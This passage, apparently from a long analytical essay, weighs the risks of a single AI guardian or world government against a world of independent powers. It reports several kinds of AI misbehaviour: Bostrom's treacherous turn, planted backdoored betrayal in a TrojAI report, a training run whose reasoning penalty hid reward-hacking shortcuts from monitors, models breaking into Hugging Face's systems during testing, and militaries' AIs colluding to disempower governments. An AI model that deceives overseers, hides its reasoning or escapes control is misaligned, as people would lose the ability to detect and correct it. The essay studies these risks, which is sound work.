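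The least tested part of the argument is the preservation of goals. Nobody has kept an AI system's goals constant for a century, let alone a million years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that events this century could shape the very long-term future, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* treats lock-in much more fully, but still says that its analysis can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. One worrying source is that an AI has to define its goals in terms of other concepts, whose meaning may change as it learns.

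They reply that an institution with no rivals could use slow and expensive methods. It could use AI no more capable than humans, examine each system's workings for as long as it liked, and reject any design it didn't fully understand. This answers the worry about cost better than the worry about unforeseen sources of drift.

But a tyranny could be permanent without preserving its goals exactly. Its ideology might change completely while the same small group kept power, and its subjects would be no freer. Random drift would help them only if it led to a regime that cared about them or was willing to give up control. Failing to align AI would not prevent lock-in either. If people keep building more capable and more numerous systems without learning to align them, Finnveden and colleagues expect the likely result to be a world ruled by misaligned AI, in which humans would be powerless whether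 or not the AI's goals ever settled.

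## Whether a singleton would fail suddenly or with warning

A tyranny is easiest to stop before it has secured its position, so how people fare under a failed singleton depends partly on how soon they learn that something is wrong. A singleton that failed by slow drift might take generations to become dangerous. One that was bad from the start, or that a small group seized in a coup, might give no sign until resistance was hopeless.

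### Failures that come without warning

A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down the whole system. A guardian on which everyone depends is one almost by definition. Engineers usually respond by adding backups, but backups don't protect against common-cause failure, in which one shared defect disables them all. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical navigation computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran software reused from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked for years. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4, so one number grew too large for the space the software reserved for it, and both computers shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket veered off course and blew itself up about forty seconds after launch.

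An AI guardian would probably run as many copies of one system. Comparing the copies would correct random errors but not a mistake built into all of them. Suppose each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If one failure in ten comes from a shared defect, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, and adding more copies would hardly reduce it. The defect might stay hidden until the guardian faced its first war or a new kind of technology. Every copy would then fail at about the same time, with no early failure to learn from.

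An AI may also behave well only while people can stop it. Bostrom calls its later betrayal the treacherous turn. In his definition, which Joe Carlsmith quotes in *Scheming AIs* (2023), an AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it grows smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and forms a singleton. Carlsmith notes that the early cooperation need not be part of a plan to gain power, since an AI could cooperate for other reasons while weak and change course once it had better options.

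*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares a planned treacherous turn to *King Lear*, in which two daughters profess great love for their father to win shares of his kingdom, then turn on him once they have them. An AI with bad goals would have a similar reason to pretend, since developers who discovered those goals would retrain it or switch it off. In Bostrom's definition, the AI has to seize power. If people chose an AI as their protective singleton, it would not need to, and it could turn on them as soon as they handed over control.

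Good behavior in tests is weak evidence that an AI is not treacherous. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a candidate guardian is treacherous. If a treacherous AI never gives itself away, it passes every test just as an honest one would, and after any number of tests the chance is still 10 per cent. If it has a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away in each test, then 300 clean results reduce the chance that the candidate is treacherous to about 0.5 per cent. So the value of testing depends on how often a treacherous AI gives itself away, which nobody can measure by watching AIs that pass.

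Some evidence suggests that treacherous turns don't arise easily. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests by the evaluation team for TrojAI, an American government research program on hidden behavior in AI. The team trained AI agents by trial and error in simple simulated environments where an observer was present and a treacherous turn would earn more reward. No agent learned to make one, but the team could easily plant the behavior by tampering with the training data or by having agents imitate examples of it. The lack of natural cases is mildly reassuring about simple agents, which could not reason about their own situation as a superintelligence could. But the planted cases are worrying even if an AI would not turn treacherous by itself, because someone who wanted to capture a guardian could build the turn into it.

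### Hanson's argument about collective suicide

A singleton with no hidden defect could also destroy civilization by making one terrible decision. Robin Hanson argues for this danger by analogy with individual suicide. Someone whose mood changes every month has to live through about a thousand months to reach the age of 83, and acting on a suicidal mood in any one of them would prevent that. If one of many governments ruins itself, the others remain, but a world government able to destroy civilization would have to avoid doing so in every period, and Hanson has in mind a future of trillions of years.

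If the chance of the fatal decision is p in each year, the chance of avoiding it for T years is (1 − p)^T, or roughly e^(−pT). With p at 1 in 100,000, a world government has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years and about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting a million. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years, p would have to be below about 1 in 950,000. If there were instead a hundred independent civilizations on separate worlds, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the chance that all of them would be gone after 100,000 years is about 1 in 10^20.

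Hanson's critics point out that independent powers don't have this advantage if each can destroy the others too. If two rival states each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of ending civilization, the chance of surviving 100,000 years would be about 14 per cent, and a world government that disarmed both would improve the odds. The present situation with nuclear weapons is arguably close to this. A world government would still need weapons for its own enforcers, but fewer parties would control them.

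Another reply is that institutions slow down rash decisions. An American political movement, for example, has to stay popular through several elections before it controls every branch of government. Suppose a suicidal mood has a one in six chance of passing each month. About one in nine such moods would last a year, and about one in 6,300 would last four years. A four-year delay on irreversible decisions would therefore block nearly all of them, while a one-year delay would block eight in nine. Delay works well if it is much longer than dangerous moods usually last.

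History offers some support for this reply. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and supplies, but his armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked with many local officials to obstruct the order. In 1856 and 1857 most of the Xhosa people of southern Africa killed their cattle because a prophecy had promised that their ancestors would return. Tens of thousands starved, but a minority had refused to take part, and the disaster did not spread to other peoples. In both cases the damage was limited because some people could disobey. AI enforcers would not disobey a guardian in this way unless its designers made that possible. A long delay is also hard to combine with protection, since a guardian has to act within hours against an engineered virus or a missile launch. Its designers could reserve the delay for irreversible decisions, but some emergencies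 might seem to require such decisions immediately.

### Slow failures

Hanson later described how a world government could end in extinction without ever making a fatal decision. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that existing forms of government seem too incompetent to run the world for long, so the danger once looked distant. Futarchy, his proposed system in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them, might be competent enough. A world futarchy with the goal of lasting as long as possible and keeping its residents happy might block every rival while cultural drift shrank the population "comfortably toward extinction," without any single year looking like a disaster.

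A guardian's goals can drift too slowly for anyone to object. If it gave up 1 per cent of its remaining restraints each year, it would have lost half of them after about 70 years. Few people would then remember how it first behaved, and most would compare its conduct with what they remembered from their youth.

A mandate can also widen by steps that each seem reasonable. A guardian set up to prevent engineered pandemics would have to watch laboratories. Because people can build laboratories in secret, it would then want to watch equipment purchases, and next the conversations in which people share methods. It might eventually regard a campaign to limit its powers as a threat, since weaker surveillance would make a pandemic more likely. Its goal would be the same at every stage. The Roman dictatorship widened more crudely. It began as an emergency office that normally lasted no more than six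 months, but Julius Caesar held it for a ten-year term and then, in 44 BC, for life. His opponents noticed and killed him within weeks, but they failed to restore the republic.

The least visible of these changes is the loss of the human skills needed to take over from an AI guardian. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material codenamed Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads, but no longer knew how to make it. Production had ended in 1989, few records remained, and most of the experts had left. Relearning the process took years and tens of millions of dollars. If a guardian ran power grids, courts and armies, and people stopped training for that work, about half of those with experience would have retired after twenty years and nearly all after forty. People could still have the legal right to dismiss the guardian long after they had become unable to manage without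 it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that dependence on AI can build up without a decisive incident. It doesn't count delegating work to AI as a permanent loss of human power as long as people keep real decision rights and could replace the system. To check that replacement is still possible, they could test every few years whether human staff can run essential services. These tests would reveal a loss of skills well before an emergency did.

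### Why a warning may not help

A slow failure gives people more time, but a warning prevents a catastrophe only if people notice it, believe it and act on it successfully. Suppose people have a 0.9 chance of noticing a warning, a 0.7 chance of believing it once they notice it, and a 0.1 chance of stopping the failure once they believe it. The chance that the warning saves them is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 6 per cent. With these illustrative numbers, improving people's ability to stop the failure would help most.

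| Case | Noticed | Believed | Acted on successfully | Failure stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess for a singleton | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Everyone notices and believes the warning | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Resistance succeeds half the time | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 32% |
| The guardian accepts correction | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 57% |

The last factor, 0.1, is the weak one under a singleton because the singleton people need to stop controls the weapons, the surveillance and perhaps the economy. Even perfect monitoring would raise the chance of success only to 10 per cent. Repeated warnings don't necessarily help much either. If ten warnings each had an independent chance of about 6 per cent of working, together they would have a 48 per cent chance. But if the 0.1 is the chance that the singleton can be stopped at all, no number of warnings can raise the total above 10 per cent.

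The figure of 0.1 assumes a singleton that resists correction. It fits a captured guardian or an AI with bad goals much better than one that has made an honest mistake and would let people correct it. The figure would also change over time, since the last factor might be high in the first decade and close to zero after the singleton had secured itself. An early warning is therefore far more useful than a later, clearer one.

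Even the first factor may be less secure than 0.9 suggests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are making it harder for researchers to test the most advanced models. It also reports that in July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident supports a more hopeful view, because if AIs tend to misbehave while people can still stop them, the world will get some warning before anyone puts one in charge of everything.

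Warning signs can fade while the behavior behind them persists. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, such as getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer, but features of the solutions that point to shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

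If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall of about a tenth while the total rose by about a quarter. The run was not part of training any released model, including Gemini 4 Argon, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. The figures don't show that it intended to hide anything, but for monitoring it makes little difference why the model left shortcuts out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. If people retrained a guardian every time its reasoning alarmed them, they might end up with one that only looked safe.

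A warning can also go unseen because nobody has yet invented the test for it. Cheng (2026) quotes the Google passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is exceptionally good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist.

### Why revolutions surprise everyone

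Penalties on speech can hide discontent among people much as the penalty in Google's run hid shortcuts. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea in 1991 to explain why almost nobody foresaw the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe. People who dislike a regime pretend to support it because opposition is dangerous, which Kuran calls preference falsification. As a result, each of them underestimates how many others feel the same. Each person also has a threshold, the share of the population that must openly oppose the regime before they will join.

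Suppose ten people will each join a protest once a certain share of the group is protesting, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests whatever the others do, but that brings opposition to only 10 per cent, so nobody else joins. If one of the thresholds of 20 falls to 10, perhaps because that person has lost a job, the second person joins and opposition reaches 20 per cent. That is enough for the third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Beforehand, the two societies look the same from outside, and even the people in them could not tell which one they lived in. In a survey after the fall of the Berlin Wall, about three-quarters of East Germans said that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

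Kuran's theory suggests that people who notice a singleton has gone wrong may stay silent because each thinks nobody else has noticed, which makes a warning less likely to spread. But the theory also gives reason for hope, since a tyranny that looks unshakeable may be one small event away from collapse. The 0.1 in the calculation could be too pessimistic for a singleton that relies on human soldiers and officials, who have thresholds too. The figure would be less pessimistic for a singleton with AI enforcers, which could also use surveillance to identify the people with the lowest thresholds and stop them before anyone followed.

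### How one region's failure warns the others

The revolutions of 1989 also spread from country to country. Each success showed people in the next country that protest could work and that Soviet troops would probably not intervene. Under a singleton, nobody would have a foreign success to learn from.

Independent countries can notice what a failing government wants to hide. On April 28, 1986, two days after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, workers at a Swedish plant detected radioactive material that had come from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government publicly admitted the accident that evening, after Sweden demanded an explanation. An equally secretive world government could have hidden the accident for longer.

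Independent countries can act on a warning without anyone's permission. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and dozens of other countries allowed it. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval because she wanted better evidence of safety. Reports of the defects arrived from Europe while the application was still pending, and the United States had only a small number of cases. A single world regulator with Kelsey's judgment would have spared everyone, but one with the judgment of the European authorities would have exposed Americans as well.

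This protection can work even when every region is about to make the same mistake, provided that they don't all make it at once. Suppose ten regions plan to adopt a technology with the same hidden defect. If all adopt it together, all ten fail. If one goes first and fails, and each of the others then has a 57 per cent chance of stopping as a result, an average of about 4.9 regions fail.

Countries often ignore such warnings, though. In March 2020 Britain ordered a national lockdown against Covid-19 two weeks after Italy did, although the Italian epidemic had already shown what was coming. The British government was free to act sooner, but independence doesn't keep a government from misjudging a threat or deciding too late.

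Having independent regions provides no warning if they all fail at the same moment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. If rival countries all ran their armies and power grids on copies of one AI, a hidden defect or a treacherous turn could cause failures in all of them on the same day, even without a singleton.

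## Permanent losses that need no ruler

Even if every country failed on the same day, civilization could recover as long as enough people survived with the freedom and knowledge to rebuild. The second premise of the severity argument is that disasters in a decentralized world usually leave such survivors. But a world with no central authority could suffer permanent losses in at least four ways. Its powers could kill everyone, competition could eliminate the things people value, humans could gradually lose control of their institutions to AI, or rival groups could divide up space on terms that nobody could later change.

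### Extinction

Extinction is the simplest permanent loss, because nobody remains to rebuild. Bostrom (2009) expected the most severe existential risks of this century to come from new technology. One example is a designed virus that spreads as easily as influenza and is as lethal as HIV.

Independent powers have trouble preventing such disasters. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that many, perhaps all, extinction risks involve a coordination problem like the one behind arms races. Even asteroid defense has this problem, since it would protect countries that paid nothing towards it.

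Extinction becomes more likely as more independent powers gain the ability to cause it, as with the two rival states that could each end civilization. Suppose 200 governments, companies and other groups could make a virus that would kill everyone, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of releasing it. The chance of a release would be about 18 per cent in a century and 86 per cent in a thousand years. If a world authority limited the number of groups to five, the chance over a thousand years would be about 5 per cent.

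A real virus, however, might not kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in varied places and circumstances and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Political separation can help people survive. In 1918 American Samoa quarantined arriving ships and had no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighboring Western Samoa let in a ship with sick passengers and lost about a fifth of its people. A virus that spread for months before causing symptoms could get past such a quarantine, but to cause extinction it would still have to reach almost every isolated community. By Rodriguez's estimates, even a small remnant would probably survive. Of these losses, extinction is the most certain to be permanent, but a war or pandemic would have to kill people almost everywhere to cause it.

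### Value erosion

Value erosion, a term coined by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is harder to recognize than extinction because the economy may keep growing while it happens. Assadi starts from the more neutral idea of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. An evolutionary future becomes value erosion if it is also far worse than what people could otherwise have had.

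The spread of farming is a possible precedent. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change. Once the population had grown, most people would have starved if they had gone back.

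Bostrom argues that today's pleasures may depend on a temporary mismatch between what people want and what would spread their genes. A man who mainly wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks, but few men do. Because people have few children and raise them slowly, the economy has outgrown the population and average incomes have risen. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double within days. Unless something limited the copying, average income would fall to whatever an upload needed to keep running and occasionally copy itself. Uploads that spent anything on art or friendship could then afford fewer copies.

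Competition might preserve some of these activities, because people use dancing, wit and poetry to show off qualities that are hard to fake, much as a peacock uses its tail. Bostrom doubts this would be enough. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads might not reproduce sexually. They could also hire auditors to verify one another's abilities, as lenders today look at bank statements rather than designer suits. And some display has little value in itself, such as the Kwakiutl ceremonies on the American Northwest coast in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

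Beings with humane interests could lose most of their share of the world's wealth without dying out. Suppose they start with 90 per cent of it, and their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while that of their more single-minded competitors grows by 3 per cent. After 500 years they are about 20,000 times richer but own only about 6 per cent of the total. After a thousand years they own about one part in 2,000. Bostrom considers even this outcome a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

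Free markets would probably not prevent this. Powerful competitors could take the humane group's property by force or by influencing governments. The group's own values might also drift, and every member who stopped caring about humor or love would join its competitors. Even among people who all wanted such lives to continue, each would have little reason to pay for it, since one person's contribution would hardly matter. Assadi notes that even if later generations stopped the competition, it might already have changed what they wanted. If technology eventually stopped advancing, no new invention would disrupt the practices that had won.

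Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but have bad long-term effects. Independent powers could coordinate well enough to do the same. Or defense could become so much stronger than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, then

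P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

With illustrative guesses of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 24 per cent. To push this minimum below 1 per cent, someone would have to be about 80 per cent sure that each condition fails. Assadi's formula assumes that humanity first avoids extinction and a takeover by AI, so the overall chance is somewhat lower. But a world government might not prevent an evolutionary future. A government that broke up after a million years would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. To stop value erosion for good, a singleton would have to be permanent, which is also why its own failure would be so severe.

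The assumption that competition otherwise wins is debatable. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and have not suffered much in competition. But this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary, because income per person can't rise forever on limited resources, and technology now changes too quickly for competition to have its full effect on institutions.

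Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Coordination is harder for states, because nobody can bind a strong state to its promises. Suppose two states agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could split the territory 60 to 40 and avoid the war, but the stronger state could then use its gains to demand more.

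Rivals might one day build robots together to enforce their treaties, if each could be sure that the other had not tampered with the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how difficult it could be to detect such tampering. Contestants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear inspection, and their programs had to cheat secretly while looking honest to expert reviewers. The winning program let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead.

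Robin Hanson doubts that a competitive future would be so bad. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploads who compete hard for work and earn little more than they need to keep running. Hanson thinks their lives could still be worth living, since they need not feel hunger or illness and competition would favor those who liked their work. Assadi leaves the question open, reporting that futurist writers disagree and that Caplan and the blogger Scott Alexander were among those who replied to Hanson. Hanson's argument is reasonable for uploads that still resemble people, but it does not apply if competition eventually removes consciousness itself. Competition has also produced much of what is good in the present world, but competitive success is different from moral worth, and the two may not go together in future.

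### Disempowerment by small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control of civilization without any AI trying to seize power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they cannot function without people. Businesses need workers, who receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumers, whose spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. If AI did most of this work, people might keep their legal rights but lose most of the leverage that protects those rights.

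States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to give them a say in government. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if AI companies come to provide most tax revenue.

Competition would make it hard to avoid replacing people with AI. A company that had humans review every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a state that relied on human officers might fall behind its rivals. Attempts to help could also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state when it no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people might be richer than today but have almost no influence over how civilization develops. In the harsher one, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities.

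The process would be hard to reverse because it removes people's means of resistance. A strike has little effect when nobody needs the strikers, and automated police could stop a revolt that human soldiers might have joined. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) adds that institutions may treat human deliberation as a delay to avoid, and so hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to judge those decisions, and eventually nobody can challenge the system. Humans could lose control of a singleton in the same way, but competition with rivals would not speed up the loss.

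Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but almost no resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a loss of control would probably not be the "global and permanent" one that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

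This is a good reason to expect conflict, but it gives less support for expecting humans to win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and their successors would have less bargaining power once employers no longer needed them. Differences between countries would protect people only if the slower adopters could withstand the faster ones, which is again Assadi's third condition, a strong advantage for defense.

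*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better and give people more effective control of their situation. The post's guess is that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

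Much depends on whether formal authority would still bring real power. British governments still act in the monarch's name, although monarchs no longer decide policy, so a ruler can keep a title long after losing power. But British kings lost power visibly. Parliament's side executed one in 1649, and another fled in 1688. If humans lost power in the same way, there would be open struggles, and humans might win some of them.

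### Dividing up space

A decentralized world might also make a permanent mistake by settling space without agreeing on who should have what. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that at technological maturity the owner of a star system could plausibly defend it against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to hit precise targets across light-years, and the defender could shield itself with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first groups to settle would keep their shares indefinitely, along with their systems of government and their values. Even a coalition of everyone else could not take a star system back without unacceptable losses.

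The value of such a future is a sum over the groups. If group i holds a share s_i of all resources and achieves a fraction v_i of the best possible value from them, the total is

V = s_1v_1 + s_2v_2 + … + s_nv_n.

Suppose one group holds 30 per cent and achieves a v of 0.9, while the others achieve 0.05. The total is about 31 per cent of the best possible future. If humanity had been on course for the full value, losing 69 per cent would count as an existential catastrophe at Greaves's lower threshold of 50 per cent, but not at the higher threshold of 90 per cent. A group that caused suffering could have a negative v.

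The loss is therefore both partial and permanent, a combination that the severity argument tends to leave out. A singleton that owned all the stars would govern everything by one set of values, which could turn out very well or very badly. Dividing the stars among several owners makes either extreme less likely.

The defensive advantage that fixes the shares would also protect people from value erosion. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the remote Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life until farming peoples had ships that could reach them. A group in space could compete hard at first and then, once it was safe, turn to what it valued. Competition between the groups continues if defense is weak, but with strong defense the starting shares last unless the owners choose to trade or change their minds.

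No one has fought across interstellar distances, and Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favor defense. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a temporary ban on settling or claiming resources in space, to give people time to decide how to divide them. Every power able to break the ban would have to agree to it.

### Powers that are separate only in name

All four cases assume that the powers are independent. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that every country's military will eventually depend on AI to protect it from other countries' AI. Developers will probably train these systems in broadly similar ways, which could give the systems reasons to undermine human control. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. The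 countries would still look like rivals until their militaries stopped obeying them. This would be a common-cause failure, so adding more countries that trained their AI in the same way would give no extra protection.

Misaligned AIs might not cooperate, since each would have to trust the other to keep its side of the bargain. Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve this by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because systems like today's neural networks may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

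A decentralized world can also produce a tyranny. Cotra notes that the leading AI companies are now within a few months of one another. If AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an overwhelming advantage. The government might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI, which might secretly obey the company's chief executive. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking both. Keeping several companies at a similar level would also help, but a closer race would leave them less time to make their AI safe.

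A country could gain a similar lead. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world GDP from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A comparable acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95 per cent. If only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals. But if several countries made such gains at about the same time, the balance of power might hardly change.

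A tyranny that arose in any of these ways would be as severe as any other failed singleton, but it would begin as a failure of the decentralized world. Caplan's 5 per cent estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government also starts from today's world of many countries. A comparison of the two arrangements should therefore include such tyrannies among the possible results of leaving the world decentralized.

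### Whether slow losses leave time to act

Value erosion and gradual disempowerment might take generations, which would give people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts them with AI takeovers and coups, where it may be too late by the time the danger is apparent. That time to respond is probably the best reason to think a decentralized world could avoid these slower losses.

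But people may not notice a slow loss in time to stop it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small reductions in human control until they had already given up their authority. It suggests tracking human control over long periods, as in longitudinal studies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that a gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event, so there may be nobody to stop and no obvious moment to object.

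Noticing the problem would not be enough either. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but global greenhouse emissions kept rising for more than three decades. Value erosion could also happen quickly. Bostrom thinks it could do so among uploads, and a country that expected its rivals to overtake it might give up its humane policies in advance.

Extra time helps only while people can still act. If each generation has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to stop the process, the chance that at least one of ten generations succeeds is 65 per cent. If the chance starts at 10 per cent but halves with each generation because people are losing influence, the total chance of success never exceeds about 19 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent and halves in the same way, the total is about 71 per cent, and most of that comes from the earliest generations.

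Assadi suspects that value erosion may be harder to prevent than more sudden dangers. If competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has, people should doubt that they can stop it by choosing well. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination between independent states may be a more promising remedy than a world government, which would risk tyranny.

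## Which world order makes suffering worse than extinction more likely

A future in which enormous numbers of beings suffered could be worse than human extinction, which would end suffering along with everything else. Such futures are the main support for the severity argument's fifth premise, that some permanent outcomes are at least as bad as extinction. They are a reason to oppose a singleton only if a singleton makes them more likely than a world of independent powers would.

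### Three kinds of suffering outcome

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. A civilization that spread through space could be large enough for suffering on that scale. By one of Bostrom's estimates, a single star could support 10^25 minds, about a million billion times the number of people alive today. Most of these minds would be digital, and philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer.

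In an astronomical suffering outcome, the victims may be only a small part of the population. If one in a million of the minds around that star were characters in violent games who really felt their injuries, and everyone else were happy, there would still be 10^19 victims, more than a billion for each person alive today. In a net suffering outcome, mostly miserable lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some time. This would happen if most uploads spent a century at painful work before a reform freed them. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, miserable lives outnumber happy ones over all of history, including the future. The upload economy could become one if no reform ever came.

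Sotala and Gloor compare these outcomes with extinction by scoring a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and a life that never begins as 0. If ten trillion people live after today, six trillion of them mostly unhappy and the rest mostly happy, the future scores −2 trillion, so extinction today, which scores 0, would be better. The scores don't reflect how intense the suffering is, and people disagree about how much weight suffering deserves. But even classical utilitarians, who might accept astronomical suffering if it came with a larger number of happy lives, would always want to avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

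*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk. This classification fits pan-generational suffering, but astronomical suffering could occur in a future that was very good overall, and Greaves's definition would not count such a future as an existential catastrophe.

### How a singleton could cause suffering

A singleton might be an AI that is indifferent to suffering. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides an animal's behavior, and Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence might make its worker robots and programs feel pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. These workers, known as suffering subroutines, might feel little joy to compensate. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. An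 AI that planned its whole economy centrally would have little use for workers who built up their own resources. It would also have no equals to cooperate with, and the need to cooperate may have given humans their empathy.

The same AI might run detailed simulations, for example to study human psychology or to estimate how often intelligent life evolves. If the simulated beings were conscious, it could repeat the suffering of Earth's evolution many times. Bostrom calls this mind crime. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, whoever ran the simulations might leave the pain in to keep them accurate.

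Even an AI with some concern for others might do these things. One that cared only about humans would ignore minds that were not human enough. A classical utilitarian AI might accept suffering to save time, since Bostrom has suggested that each second's delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives. Spending a year designing robots that could not suffer would then lose about 3 × 10^21 lives. The size of the danger depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer, and on how hard it is to design workers that feel no pain, neither of which is known.

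A human ruler could cause suffering deliberately. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines leaders with high levels of the Dark Tetrad traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness without guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had plotters' executions filmed, and Speer recalled that he had the film shown again and again. People with such traits may be more common among political leaders than in the general population, since they want power more and may be better at getting it. If one of them used aligned AI and an uploaded mind to rule the world permanently, nobody could restrain their cruelty.

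Althaus and Baumann admit the evidence about what such leaders do to the world is fairly weak. Historians may notice malice more readily in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better. Most studies of psychopaths have used prisoners, who are probably unlike the careful, strategic people who would be most dangerous in power. Such people could also cheat on today's personality tests, which rely heavily on interviews and questionnaires.

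A regime with no sadists could be as cruel as a sadistic one. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. A singleton that enforced this belief and could keep prisoners alive indefinitely might punish them forever.

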